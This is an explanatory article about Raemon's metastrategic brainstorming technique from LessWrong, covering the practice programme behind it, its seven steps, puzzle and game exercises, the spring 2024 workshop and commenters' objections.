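# Metastrategic brainstorming: Raemon's technique for choosing how to approach a hard problem

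## The training programme behind the technique

Metastrategic brainstorming is a technique for hard problems that a person does not know how to approach. Before starting on the problem, or after getting stuck, the person spends a few minutes listing ways to find an approach, then picks one and tries it. The list could include asking an adviser, looking for related problems or taking a nap.

The technique comes from Raemon, who works on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, decision-making and the risks of artificial intelligence. Raemon has been an organiser there since 2011 and is also a moderator. He tried out some of the training at Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley, California. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, also runs the venue.

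Raemon wanted a tool for confusing problems, which have no known method of solution and where it is unclear even what would count as progress. Choosing a research direction in a field whose experts disagree about the basic questions is confusing in this sense, whereas a complicated tax return is merely laborious, because an accountant knows the rules. Raemon (2024), in *“Metastrategic Brainstorming”, a core building-block skill*, says that some people feel so overwhelmed by such problems that they give up at the start, while others misjudge what counts as progress and work on the wrong thing. Misdirected work is probably harder to notice, because it feels productive. In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), Raemon recalls doing this in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where it was easy to tinker with whatever was within reach, even though much of it was irrelevant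 to beating the level.

Raemon points out in the same retrospective that a confusing problem may have no experts to copy, so the usual advice to copy people who are already good at something may not apply. The technique that would solve the problem may not exist yet, or may be described somewhere online in words that nobody would think to search for. This is the reason for training people to find approaches for themselves. Raemon calls metastrategic brainstorming the most important skill that the year of practice was meant to build.

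### Feedback loops and deliberate practice

A feedback loop is a cycle of acting, seeing the result and adjusting. An archer has a good one because the arrow lands within a second or two, and the archer can see how far it missed and on which side. One LessWrong commenter, replying to Raemon, separated three qualities that make a loop better or worse. Speed is how soon the result arrives. Noise is how much of the result comes from chance; high-frequency traders get results almost at once but struggle to tell skill from luck. Richness is how much information each result carries. Someone whose message on a dating site goes unanswered learns almost nothing, while two people talking in person learn a great deal. People can also improve a loop. A forecaster may wait months to learn only whether a prediction came true, but one who wrote down the reasoning at the time can go back and see which step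 failed.

In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), Raemon starts from the claim that hard things are hard because they have bad feedback loops, and that some of the most important work has the worst ones. Raemon also predicts that people can learn to think better even in fields with poor feedback, if they learn to invent feedback loops and then practise a lot.

The kind of practice matters. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who studied how people become experts, used the term "deliberate practice" to mean effortful work at the edge of one's ability, with clear feedback and proven training methods. A violin student with a good teacher practises this way. Matuschak observes in *Knowledge work rarely involves deliberate practice* that most office workers instead spend their days doing the job, like a footballer who tries to get fit only by playing matches.

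Ericsson used the term "purposeful practice" for practice that has the focus, goals and feedback of deliberate practice but lacks its proven methods. In *Raemon’s Deliberate (“Purposeful?”) Practice Club* (2023), a written dialogue, one participant guessed that Raemon would almost always be doing purposeful practice. That seems right, because nobody has a proven course of training for confusing problems, and so there is no equivalent of a violin teacher. Someone who practises without such a teacher can work for years and still achieve far less than they would have with good instruction.

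To judge whether the practice is working, Raemon borrows a test from Romeo Stevens, another LessWrong user, quoting partly from memory. According to Stevens, people who practise with a correct picture of what causes the skill often improve astonishingly fast. Someone who practises hard and does not improve probably has the wrong picture, and is "pulling on fake levers".

### The five elements

By 2023 Raemon had spent about twelve years trying to think better, with some improvement but nothing overwhelmingly obvious. The new plan was to practise on confusing problems until the gain was demonstrable, and to run small workshops for others along the way. After a couple of weeks of testing, the approach had five elements:

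- Deliberate practice: the trainee does difficult mental exercises in a variety of fields, choosing ones where it is obvious how well the attempt went.
- Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking: after checking the answer, the trainee asks what would have been a better way to reach it, and tries to extract as many lessons as possible from each exercise.
- A better practice loop: the trainee finds or designs new exercises that lie closer to the real goal, still have a checkable result, and still have something left to teach.
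- A better real-life loop: the trainee looks for places in a job or main project where poor reasoning holds things up, and works out how to reflect on them, even though results there arrive slowly and are hard to read.
- "Illegible goodness": the trainee also tries things that seem vaguely helpful for reasons that are hard to state. Raemon thinks some earlier training leaned on this too heavily, but would not drop it.

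Raemon's main idea, stated twice and the second time in large type, is that the feedback loop is the primary product. Solving a puzzle gives a trainee a right answer and perhaps a lesson, but Raemon wants the trainee to leave with a personal routine that keeps producing improvement after the puzzles run out. Raemon argues for this by criticising existing rationality training, where "rationality" means noticing which ways of thinking work and getting better at them. The feedback in such training is either quick and reliable but only loosely related to anything that matters, as with a quiz on cognitive biases, or it tracks what matters but takes years, during which luck swamps any effect of the training. Raemon considers the lack of feedback that is quick, reliable and relevant the most important open problem in the field.

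In a long comment on the post, one reader objected to the emphasis on feedback loops, arguing that they suit engineering, where people know what they are aiming for, but not early-stage science. Darwin, for example, boarded the *Beagle* believing, like nearly every other naturalist, that species were permanent. The commenter doubted that feedback could have led him to the idea that species change before he had thought of it, and feared that someone who insists on clear feedback will either drop such murky questions or force them into a precise form too soon.

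Raemon replied that the post was about how to train, and agreed that researchers should not choose their research questions by the quality of the feedback. Raemon also conceded that physics puzzles were inadequate as exercises, and said the project would count as failing if six months of work did not produce much better ones. This answers the worry about research habits, but it answers the Darwin example less well, because Darwin's difficulty was formulating the question and a puzzle book supplies questions already formulated.

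### Three nested loops

Raemon began with *Thinking Physics*, a book of physics puzzles that require little formal mathematics. In the smallest loop of the training, Raemon worked on a puzzle until 95% confident of the answer, looked up the solution, and thought about better ways to solve it. The grade depended partly on getting the answer right, but mainly on learning something new about how to think. Raemon then chose another puzzle, preferring one that looked likely to teach a lot.

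Raemon also checked two broader things, more slowly. The first was whether Raemon was getting better at *Thinking Physics* puzzles in general. The second, which was slower still, was whether Raemon was getting better at the day job, and which other exercises would help most with the vague problems that came up there.

Each loop checks whether apparent progress in the loop inside it carries over. The check on puzzle-solving would expose a trainee who collected insights from every puzzle but solved no more of them, and only the check on the day job would expose one who became excellent at physics puzzles but no better at anything else. The evidence gets worse in the outer loops, however. Puzzles come with answers, but Raemon's job included designing forum software to help people make intellectual progress, and in the practice club dialogue Raemon admitted to feeling "in the dark" about whether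 any of Lightcone's projects were helping. Even in the smallest loop, the answer key settles only the minor part of the grade, and Raemon had to judge whether a puzzle had taught anything about thinking.

Raemon started with physics puzzles because they were available, and did not claim they were the best place to begin. Replacing them would have been a good outcome of the project.

### Working from both ends

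Raemon places possible exercises on a scale. At one end are concrete tasks with clear results but little connection to anyone's real aims, such as memorising a list of cognitive biases. At the other end are the aims themselves, which matter a great deal but give almost no usable feedback. *Thinking Physics* is near the concrete end, but slightly closer to real work than memorising biases. Further along the scale, Raemon's index to the *Feedbackloop-First Rationality* series gives the example of predicting how one's own plans will turn out and learning how far to trust those predictions.

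Two organisations had shaped Raemon's view of the subject, and by Raemon's account both started with broad, vague goals. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in short workshops, wanted to produce formidable, clear-thinking people. Leverage Research wanted to solve psychology as part of a plan for large-scale social change. Both worried that if they trained people on something easy to measure, they would end up pursuing the measure instead of the goal, so they made their aims more concrete only as far as they had to. Leverage found it hard to know what went on in people's heads and ended up developing introspection training. CFAR watched whether participants seemed to understand and value the workshop, and whether they went on to do impressive things.

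Raemon learned techniques from both and still used them often, but was dissatisfied with how the approach had turned out and decided to start with concrete problems instead. Raemon planned to get good at physics puzzles first, as proof of being able to get good at anything at all, and then move on to vaguer tasks, perhaps research projects of about a week.

Raemon changed that plan to suit the people who came to the early test workshops. Raemon was willing to spend months on a speculative programme, but they were willing to spend only a few days, and a few days of physics puzzles would do little for them unless the puzzles connected to their own work. So after the puzzles, Raemon had them ask which of the skills carried over to their jobs, which skills they wished they had there, and what exercises might build those. If they couldn't think of an exercise, they could at least build more reflection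 into the working day. Raemon came to think that training works best when it starts from both the puzzles and the job, with exercises in between that gradually become more relevant and less clear-cut, but describes this as a guess.

### The comparison with CFAR

In February 2024, *Rationality Research Report* contrasted Raemon's approach with CFAR's more sharply. It describes a CFAR workshop as an intense weekend in which people were introduced to a large number of tools. Most tools would not help most people, but each person would hopefully find one to three that were useful immediately, along with a sense that more was possible and a general habit of attacking problems systematically. Raemon wanted to spend one or two weeks teaching a set of closely related skills that add up to one deeper skill, then hold weekly practice or check-in sessions for the next six to twelve months so that the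 skills became part of people's lives.

The description of CFAR is Raemon's impression of how its workshops worked, and the alternative was mostly a plan at the time. The workshop Raemon ran that spring lasted four days, and the weekly coaching was postponed because it was expensive and the material was still changing. In practice, the workshop differed from CFAR's mainly in its narrower choice of skills. Raemon later suggested a version in which participants would live at Lighthaven for three or four weeks and work on an ambitious, confusing project with occasional lessons, and thought this version was the most likely to work.

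Raemon's programme also differs from CFAR in its motives. Some CFAR leaders had presented rationality as worth pursuing for its own sake, while hoping that it would lead people to work on threats to humanity's survival. Raemon suspected that this hope made it harder for staff to help participants discover their own goals. Raemon's programme does not try to help people find their goals, and it gives priority to people who already seem likely to work on those threats.

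### From August 2023 to June 2024

The post setting out the five elements appeared in August 2023. The next month, in a public dialogue with Raemon titled *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning*, Bird Concept (2023) called the proposal one of those "huge if true" ideas that people had talked about for years.

In November Raemon opened the practice club and reported on a month of hard practice at *Downwell*, a video game of fast reflexes. Raemon had recorded sessions and watched them in slow motion, noted the cause of each injury, studied expert players and drilled separate movements, but had barely improved. Suspected causes included poor sleep and playing while tired. A reflex game is weak evidence about training for confusing problems, but the episode showed that this kind of practice uses up the best hours of the day. By the following February Raemon estimated that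 noticeable improvement took 30 to 50 hours for a video game and 40 hours for *Thinking Physics*.

Early in 2024 a colleague objected to the whole plan. The colleague argued that deep habits of mind are very hard to teach, that a three-month course might take a year or two to develop, and that teaching one important skill many people lacked looked more promising. Raemon disagreed, but reasoned that anyone who claimed to be able to teach better planning should be able to come up with a better plan. After an hour of thinking, Raemon had several, including weekly coaching, paid assistants to help researchers stay on track, and a search for skills people could learn quickly.

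In the February report, Raemon continued that search and settled on the skill of making plans ten times better than one's current plan, a figure that was an ambition, not a measurement. The person comes up with several exciting plans, looks for the flaws in each and repairs them, estimates what each is worth, and then switches to the best one. Raemon thought switching was perhaps the hardest part, since it can mean giving up things the old plan would have achieved, and that having real alternatives made it less painful. A commenter replied that most of life is already close to optimal and that people who hunt for spectacular plans will mostly waste their time. A helicopter would get him to work faster, he said, but after counting the cost he should still drive. Raemon answered that the method is for ambitious goals that lack well-established practices. That limits its use to goals that largely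 overlap with confusing problems.

The four-day workshop followed, and Raemon described it on 6 April 2024 in *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report*. Its central exercise asked participants for at least two plans at each of several levels, from the overall goal down to the details of carrying it out. Anyone who struggles to think of a second plan cannot do this, so the report describes the ability to generate many ideas for strategies as the core skill on which all the others depend. Raemon already called this skill metastrategic brainstorming in the report, and admitted to not having taught it very well. On 11 June 2024 Raemon published a separate post on the skill, with step-by-step instructions.

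## How to do metastrategic brainstorming

The instructions depend on the difference between a strategy, which is a way of tackling the problem itself, and a metastrategy, which is a way of finding strategies. In Raemon's example from war, sending cavalry on a surprise attack is a strategy. Inventing a tabletop war game to think the situation through, or asking an adviser, is a metastrategy, because it may lead the commander to the idea of a surprise attack. In intellectual work, solving a particular simpler problem is a strategy, and looking for related problems that might be solvable and give some insight is a metastrategy.

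The line between strategy and metastrategy is blurry. In a later post, *Metastrategy = Cultivating good “luck surface area”?*, Raemon suggests that people who already know how to handle a situation are using strategy, while people who don't know have to send their thoughts in new directions and see what turns up. Raemon compares this to increasing one's "luck surface area", which means getting into more situations where something valuable might happen unpredictably, for example by going to events. Raemon at first wondered whether metastrategy was the same as increasing luck surface area, but a friend pointed out that someone may read a book knowing that it will supply a crucial fact, which involves little luck. Raemon concluded that luck is only part of metastrategy, though usually the more important part, and admitted that deciding to spend a long time mastering a field starts to look like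 ordinary strategy again.

The exact boundary matters little in practice. The distinction is meant to keep people from working on the problem during the few minutes they have set aside for deciding how to work on it.

### When to do it

Raemon switches to metastrategic brainstorming in three situations. The first is sitting down to a problem already known to be hard, and the second is starting to feel stuck, annoyed or frustrated. The third is noticing that Raemon has settled on the first plan that came to mind, and suspecting that it isn't the best one. In each case, Raemon must also expect the problem to take at least 30 minutes, because brainstorming isn't worth the time on a shorter one.

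The last trigger is probably the easiest to miss, because a person who is making progress on a plan does not feel stuck. Raemon's later post *What's my goal?* gives an example. Raemon is writing a proposal for what the team should do next, and has happily spent a couple of days filling in the details. But the boss has allowed a couple of weeks and wants help choosing a direction, so the first week would be better spent exploring very different ideas.

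### The seven steps

Raemon then goes through these steps:

1. Open a document. Ideas on the page do not have to stay in memory while the person looks for more.
2. Write down the goal, or all of the goals if there are several, so that there is something to judge the ideas against.
3. Set a timer for 5 to 10 minutes and list metastrategies, without trying to solve the problem itself.
4. Look through the list for one that seems at least reasonably promising.
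5. Try it.
6. If nothing on the list appeals, brainstorm more. Taking a break, having a nap and asking a friend for help all count as metastrategies.
7. After solving the problem, write down which strategies and metastrategies helped, in a place where the note is likely to come to mind again.

Writing down the goal can be enough to change what a person does next. In *What's my goal?* Raemon describes fiddling with a level of the puzzle game *Portal 2*. After asking the question, Raemon looked at the exit and saw that one obstacle stood in the way, and that none of the fiddling would have removed it. Raemon also describes asking the question about a heated argument and realizing, with embarrassment, that the aim had been to look smart. Raemon needed to change the other person's mind, which required finding out what that person believed. *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*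 adds a way to use the goal later, when choosing from the list. Raemon asks of each idea whether it would be surprising if it failed to help, and prefers the ideas for which the answer is yes.

Raemon emphasizes the third step most, and wants people to set a real timer, particularly while they are learning, because it takes a while to stop thinking about the problem directly. A deeper reason is that a person facing a confusing problem may be thinking about it in the wrong way, and more thinking of the same kind will not correct that. Even someone who would eventually have solved the problem may have been working on it very inefficiently.

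The sixth step ensures that everyone can finish the exercise with something to try. Raemon takes naps seriously after spending about five hours a day on physics puzzles for two weeks and being useless in the evenings. Raemon tells workshop participants who think they can't sleep to lie down in a completely dark room anyway, with their devices outside, since at worst they will mull over the problem in a more relaxed way.

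The final step turns the exercise into a feedback loop. Different people benefit from different metastrategies, so each person needs a record of what has worked for them. As Raemon words it, though, the step comes only after a success, so someone who followed it exactly wouldn't know how often the same metastrategies had failed. It would be better to record failures too.

### Filling the list

Raemon recommends including conceptual metastrategies (such as breaking the problem into smaller pieces), physical ones (such as taking a walk or getting a drink of water) and social ones (such as asking a friend). Social ones may be out of place in a training exercise but are fine in real work. *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, an account by someone who attended a workshop of Raemon's in October 2024, gives further conceptual examples, such as looking for the smallest thing that would make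 progress or reveal something new, and trying to prove that a favourite approach cannot work. The participant had once been sure of a solution to a puzzle, learned from the game that it was wrong, and then found the right one immediately. Pretending from the start that the favourite is impossible might give the same benefit sooner.

Raemon has more suggestions but is reluctant to share them. In the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report*, Raemon explains that people who start with a long list get less practice at inventing their own strategies. Raemon did later publish the skills that had come up most often during the year of practice, reasoning that making everyone discover everything for themselves was probably not worth it.

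A beginner may sit through several minutes of the timer with an empty page. Raemon advises lowering one's standards and writing down a few bad ideas, which can lead to better ones. LessWrong's *Babble and Prune*, which borrows from algorithm design, is based on the same idea. A person first produces ideas freely (babble) and only then discards the weak ones (prune). Pruning is necessary to avoid ending up with many bad ideas, but doing it too early may discard ideas that needed more time.

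Raemon developed the skill through the Babble Challenges, a series of exercises on LessWrong. Bird Concept posted the first in October 2020, asking readers to list 50 ways to send something to the moon, and to finish the list in less than an hour. Bird Concept's own ideas included a massive trampoline and a bird in a spacesuit. Ideas could be as stupid as readers liked, but reaching 50 mattered, because Bird Concept often felt out of ideas, forced out three more silly ones, and then had one that was not bad.

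This did not happen to everybody. One person who reached 50 found some more plausible answers late in the list, but thought the silly ones had only filled the time until then, though they acknowledged that introspection is unreliable. They also found that reaching 50 depended mostly on how willing one was to keep reusing a few general tricks. *The Trouble With Babbles* criticizes the format for this, because carrying a golf ball while jumping to the moon from a high platform, a high ladder, or the top of a human pyramid could count as three new ideas. Raemon's exercise sets a time instead of a number, so there is less reason to pad the list. The different kinds of metastrategy also help, because taking a walk and having a conversation are not variations on the same idea.

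After generating ideas, Raemon often prefers to go "breadth first", trying about three plans a little before committing to any. The aim is to see whether one is far better than the original.

### Raemon's own example

Partway through writing the June post, Raemon got stuck and used the technique. The goals were to write the post quickly and to convey a fairly deep skill. Raemon set a timer for six minutes and listed ideas, mostly by recalling tools that had helped with writer's block. When the ideas ran out, Raemon asked what would be missing if it were really important to keep going, and what would make the post ten times more impactful. Both questions had helped before. Raemon was getting good ideas, so did not bother to write down bad ones.

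Some of the most promising ideas served speed and others served depth, and Raemon doubted that the ideas would work quickly enough. Raemon wanted to finish in one sitting but allowed one more minute, and in that minute thought of first outlining everything the finished post had to contain. Raemon made the outline, and it looked doable.

The example makes the steps easy to follow but is weak evidence that they work. Raemon already had tools for writer's block, a familiar problem, but the technique is meant for problems where a person lacks tools. Many writers would also have thought of an outline without a timer. Raemon was slightly dissatisfied with the post because it did not explain how a person comes up with strategies. That step still felt like magic, and Raemon hoped that practice on puzzles and games would teach it.

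### What it costs

Raemon does not calculate what share of a task the brainstorm takes, but five to ten minutes is 17% to 33% of a 30-minute task, which is a lot to spend on deciding how to begin. *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* records a rule of thumb that Raemon offered at the October workshop, which is to spend about 10% of one's time on "meta", or thinking about how to work. By that rule, a five-minute brainstorm suits a 50-minute task and a ten-minute one suits a 100-minute task. The 30-minute threshold in the June post is therefore too low, unless the person is quick, as Raemon is. Raemon says in the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* that finding two real alternatives takes a couple of minutes, which is only about 7% of a 30-minute task.

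Whether the brainstorm is worth the time also depends on how often it finds something. If it has a one-in-five chance of finding an approach that halves the work, it saves a tenth of the task on average. That is 3 minutes of a 30-minute task, which is less than the brainstorm took, but 18 minutes of a three-hour task. These odds are invented, and Raemon gives no measured ones. The calculation also leaves out the practice a beginner gets from the longer version, and the possibility that a confusing problem may never be solved without the brainstorm.

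### Why Raemon considers the skill central

Much of Raemon's other advice assumes that a person can produce alternatives. In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, Raemon recommends having at least three hypotheses before spending a large chunk of time on something. This includes plans, since a plan is a hypothesis that doing a certain thing is the best way to reach a goal. Someone with one plan easily gets tunnel vision and fails to notice when it is doomed. A second plan helps, but the person may then treat every piece of evidence as a point for one or the other. With three, which the person must actually believe in, Raemon finds it much more natural to keep thinking of new ones.

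In *Split and Commit*, Duncan Sabien had already recommended keeping at least two hypotheses active on any question that matters. Sabien's example is breaking news that somebody may have done something horrible. The news makes it more likely that the person did it, but also that they are the target of a smear campaign, or that the story is technically correct but leaves out something important. When a commenter pointed out the overlap, Raemon agreed that the rule of three was basically a reformulation of Sabien's advice for a different group of problems.

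Raemon argues for three plans rather than two based on what thinking feels like, and nobody in these discussions compares people who had two plans with people who had three. The number may matter less than how different the plans are. Raemon came to a similar view in the comments, proposing "3 plans, 2 frames, and a crux". At least two of the three plans should be based on different ways of looking at the problem, and anyone with an obvious favourite should identify a crux, which is something they could observe later that would make them switch.

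*Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, written by a participant, reports that Raemon thought metastrategic brainstorming was 40–60% of the skill of making better plans. Raemon replied that this figure applies to really difficult problems, such as most open-ended research, founding most companies, or steering through the arrival of extremely powerful AI within 3 to 10 years. For these problems, Raemon thinks people need to be able to invent, in under a minute, a metastrategy they have never thought of before. Much of the value is indirect, because what people need in the end is some other, more specific thing, and brainstorming is how they are likely to find it. For moderately hard problems, Raemon expects that about five simple prompts will turn out to give most people 50–85% of the value of learning the whole skill.

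Raemon called this a bet, said there was no data behind it, and offered to make it specific enough to wager on. It would be hard to test as stated, since it is unclear what the percentages refer to. The concession about prompts is more useful because, if it is right, most people with a moderately hard problem could skip most of the training and keep a short list of questions on their desk.

Raemon had not settled on the five prompts, but has since moved in this direction. *What's my goal?* began a series of short prompts, in which Raemon tries out the principle that a way of thinking is incomplete until someone has broken it down into simple sentences that people understand immediately. Another prompt in the series is to ask why the problem is hard and what to do about that. The person lists enough difficulties that the problem would be easy without them, then brainstorms solutions to each.

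### Objections

A commenter on the June post pointed out that brainstorming is only one metastrategy. It worked well for them when they had lots of ideas and no obvious place to start. At other times they did better to go for a walk with the problem loosely in mind, talk to a friend who thought in the right way, or look through old notes on ways of framing problems. They wanted to separate deciding to look for a metastrategy from deciding to brainstorm, and noticed that this leads to a regress, since one could then ask how to choose between ways of choosing. They concluded that taste has to settle it at some point.

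Raemon agreed and considered adding a caveat to the post. The objection seems correct, but it weakens Raemon's case only slightly. Two weeks later, commenting on a workshop attendee's *Metastrategy get started guide*, Raemon described the core of metastrategy as spending any significant share of one's time thinking about how to do strategy at all. A person can do that on a walk, but without a written list to choose from or a timer to bring them back.

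In the same exchange, Raemon said that some people had found the process, or Raemon's way of demonstrating it, too rigid and orderly. Raemon thought that some of them should learn to work this way, because anyone who can't write out their thinking is missing good ways to extend their working memory, but accepted that writing is not always the right move. The argument about memory is a good one, but a typed list isn't the only way to extend working memory. When Raemon had trouble picturing a physics problem that unfolded over time, the solution was to draw each moment on a separate sheet of translucent paper and look through the stack.

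The most serious objection comes from the commenter on *Rationality Research Report* who rejected commuting by helicopter. The commenter argued that planning is a kind of search, in which a person has to divide their time between looking widely for new ideas and refining the ones already found. Finding a plan a hundred times better would take mostly wide searching, which will usually fail. The person then goes back to the obvious plan, discovers that only starting work will reveal the real difficulties, and wishes they had started at once. The commenter also doubted that one clever person could beat the tens of thousands of others who have already looked for improvements. Long-term research programmes might be an exception, but even there the commenter expected small gains.

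Raemon replies that this kind of planning is for ambitious goals without established practices. That answers the point about the tens of thousands of others, since they have not already explored such goals, but it does not show that much better plans exist for those goals. Raemon reports often finding a better way to reach a goal when forced to think of alternatives, but this relies on Raemon's own judgment of which way is better.

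The objection has less force against metastrategic brainstorming than against the search for spectacular plans. The timer limits the time lost to about ten minutes, and a person who is stuck only needs a way to get moving again. Another commenter on the same report suggested making two plans and choosing between them. The second probably won't be ten times better, but making it builds the habit of looking for alternatives. Raemon replied that something like this had already come up as a necessary intermediate step.

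A commenter on *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* advised people who don't yet know the hard parts of a problem to dive in and try things, and to hold off on proposing solutions once they do know. Someone who brainstorms before working on the problem may be guessing about difficulties they haven't met. Briefly trying three plans is a reasonable compromise, because it gives the person some experience of the problem before they have to choose.

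## The exercises, the workshops and what participants reported

Raemon wants people to be able to use the seven steps in the middle of a frustrating problem, which takes practice. Most of the practice uses toy exercises, which are puzzles and games that have checkable answers and train skills meant for real work. A learner who gets stuck on one can try a metastrategy and find out within an hour or two whether it helped.

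### Thinking Physics and GPQA

*Thinking Physics* introduces each topic with a multiple-choice question before explaining it. One question that Raemon recommends, "The Expansion of Nothing", is about what happens to the hole in a metal disc when the disc gets hot. The hole grows along with the metal, though it's easy to imagine the metal swelling inwards and closing it.

In *Exercise: Solve “Thinking Physics”*, Raemon turns the routine of working to 95% confidence into an exercise for other people. They must also write down a probability for every answer before they look up the solution, because without a written number, people tend to remember having been more or less right. The probabilities for less likely answers are useful too, since someone whose top two answers are both wrong learns that their whole picture of the problem was off. Raemon suggests working for 20 minutes alone and 20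 with a partner, then discussing for 20 how they could have solved the problem better. Participants may not use the internet or any help other than their partner's.

A commenter on the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* doubted that beginners who claimed 95% confidence would be right that often. Raemon agreed that the exercise is hard but said the point is to keep thinking until one understands the problem thoroughly, rather than settling for close enough, which makes the 95% mainly a rule for when to stop.

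Raemon spent about 50 hours on these questions over two weeks, not counting weekends, which is slightly more than the later estimate of 40 hours for noticeable improvement. Raemon felt significantly better at the questions by the end, but got one of the last five wrong after aiming to miss none. This happened because Raemon was exhausted and short of time, and answered while still confused about one part of the problem.

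Five questions are too few to measure this kind of accuracy. Someone who is right 95% of the time will miss at least one of the five questions about 23% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time will get all five right about a third of the time. Raemon had considered using 20 questions, but a single question could take days. The exercise post also gives no score from before the training, so the improvement is Raemon's own impression.

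GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions that experts wrote so that a web search would not easily give the answers. Here too, Raemon has people work until they are 95% confident in an answer, but lets them use the internet, which makes the exercise more like ordinary research. They may not use language models, mainly because people who download the questions promise not to leak them to those models. Raemon prefers to give unlimited time, but people at workshops get an hour and a half or two hours, so some have to answer before they are ready.

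### Planning a whole level of Baba Is You

In *Baba Is You*, the rules of each level appear as blocks of words, which the player can push around to change the rules. Most people play by moving things and seeing what happens. In Raemon's *Exercise: Planmaking, Surprise Anticipation, and “Baba is You”*, the learner instead has to look at the screen and write a complete plan before making a move. Raemon prefers to give the exercise to people who have never played, because they also have to guess how the game works and what counts as winning.

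The learner writes down everything that looks relevant, guesses how each object will behave, and lists the steps of a solution. A learner who gets stuck spends ten minutes on metastrategic brainstorming and tries to list at least ten ideas. The learner then estimates how likely each step is to go as expected and thinks about what else might happen. If another outcome seems more likely, the plan needs to change.

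The learner plays only after planning, and immediately sees where the plan fails. Raemon recommends another ten-minute brainstorm after each failure. After three serious attempts the learner may experiment freely, and the exercise ends with ten minutes of reflection. It takes two to three hours and is meant to train people for problems where experiments are slow or they only get one try. Raemon had tested it on about six people and did not know whether the skill would carry over.

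Participants were often overconfident. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raemon describes young, smart people who were 90% sure of plans that failed. Raemon thought a later group, which included more experienced AI safety researchers, did better. One of them found the right plan on the first try, and another failed but had given suitably low odds of success. A third gave each of three attempts about even odds and was surprised every time. Raemon later added that the complete beginners had successfully planned the first couple of levels, which are much easier, and admitted that this weakened the story.

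It is less clear that the exercise makes anyone better at planning. According to *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, people commonly conclude from it that thinking ahead never works and that low-effort experiments are incredibly powerful, which is nearly the opposite of what Raemon wants to teach. But the participant who wrote this also learned something more useful after doing three levels and thinking about them at length, which was that they had made the same kind of mistake in all three by ruling out possibilities too early.

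A local meetup group tried the exercise without Raemon. One member, who runs a policy nonprofit, did two rounds of planning and metastrategy on a level called "Tiny Pond" and was still very stuck. That member then worked with a partner on another level and solved it after one round, though the partner may explain the success. The organiser had played the game years before and found "Tiny Pond" too easy, so it is difficult to choose a level that suits a whole group.

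### "How could I have thought that faster?"

After each puzzle, Raemon has people ask how they could have reached the answer sooner. The question comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who wrote on Twitter that he asked himself this whenever something surprised him. Raemon made it into an exercise in *The “Think It Faster” Exercise* (2024).

The learner lists the steps they took, and then the fewest steps that an impossibly clever person would need. They cross wasted steps off the real list and add steps to the ideal one until it no longer looks like magic. The remaining differences suggest what to learn. People often protest that they couldn't have done better, and Raemon asks them which skills would have helped if they had already practised them for 20 or 100 hours. Since skills take a long time to build, Raemon also has them turn each one into a short instruction they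 can follow now, such as trying the simplest thing first.

Raemon's main example is the design of a tool for LessWrong authors to check AI-generated definitions of the jargon in their posts. Raemon had spent three days on it when a colleague, Oliver Habryka, said that the information was badly organised and made a far better version in 20 minutes. Raemon concluded that it would have been faster to ask Habryka earlier, to start with the simplest design, or to list everything the design had to achieve instead of trading one aim against another. Raemon also noticed that the project had involved hardly any metastrategic brainstorming, even though Raemon tells other people that it is often worth doing for a job of a few hours.

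One risk of the exercise is hindsight bias. Once people know the answer, they can always invent a short path to it, even one they had no reason to take at the time. Raemon partly guards against this by having learners choose a task from the coming week, plan how they will apply the lesson to it, and predict whether the plan will work.

The full exercise takes about an hour, which is too long to do often. *“Think it Faster” worksheet* (2025), a shorter guide, also recommends a five-minute version that keeps only the most important thoughts. After about two years of practice, Raemon was using the short version around three times a week and thought most of the value came from it. Raemon suspected that workshop participants got interesting results on the day but little lasting benefit, because they had no good system for keeping up new habits.

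### The habits Raemon kept

In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, Raemon lists the habits that proved useful both in the exercises and at work, including rest. *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* mentions a participant who doubted that breaks would help, but got stuck, took one, and got unstuck almost immediately.

Another habit is to notice when a problem has become too complicated to hold in one's head and move it onto paper, a whiteboard or a spreadsheet. Raemon likes spreadsheets with collapsible sections because they can hide the parts of a problem that aren't needed at the moment.

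Raemon also learned to be more patient, but is still not very patient. People facing a confusing problem can be tempted to pick a solution just to get moving, and their plan may then depend on an assumption that nobody has examined. Sometimes getting moving is the right choice, but Raemon thinks people should at least be able to tolerate the discomfort of being confused when it isn't.

Patience is easier for someone who knows what real understanding feels like. In the early *Thinking Physics* sessions, Raemon would feel fairly sure, run out of ideas, check the answer, and usually be wrong. Eventually Raemon understood one problem so clearly that any other answer would have been surprising. Raemon still made mistakes after that, mostly by rushing, but could tell which parts of an explanation were vague.

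The last habit is to reason back from the goal. In *Baba Is You*, this means asking what a level must look like when it is solved, and then what must come just before that. Raemon accepts that someone starting a company can often do well by following whatever looks promising, but thinks that few outcomes would count as success against threats to humanity's survival, and that many tempting projects lead to none of them. For a complex plan, Raemon recommends having at least one complete chain of steps from present resources to the goal.

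### The spring 2024 workshop

Raemon ran the first workshop with Eli Tyre, whom Raemon had hired to help. Participants paid $200 and sent in their plans for the next week or two and the next six months. The *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* gives the schedule:

- Day 1: participants worked on a puzzle with dots and a grid without being told the goal, answered a GPQA question, and asked how they could have thought faster. They also played *Luck Be a Landlord*, a slot-machine game, while estimating the value of their choices. They made predictions throughout the day.
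- Day 2: they answered a series of questions about their long-term plans and wrote at least two different plans that they found compelling.
- Day 3: in the morning they chose their own exercises, and in the afternoon they did real work on their best alternative plan, so that it would feel like a real option.
- Day 4: they planned the following week, considering at least two possibilities, and predicted which of their new habits would last.

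For most of the workshop, people worked alone while Raemon and Tyre went round talking to them. A commenter objected to the game *Luck Be a Landlord* because success depends largely on guessing what its designer would have thought fun or fair, a skill of little use elsewhere. Raemon agreed that many of the skills were specific to games, but thought the game was still good practice for comparing research plans numerically the next day. Even so, Raemon wrote in the workshop report that the simplest improvement would be to drop the game.

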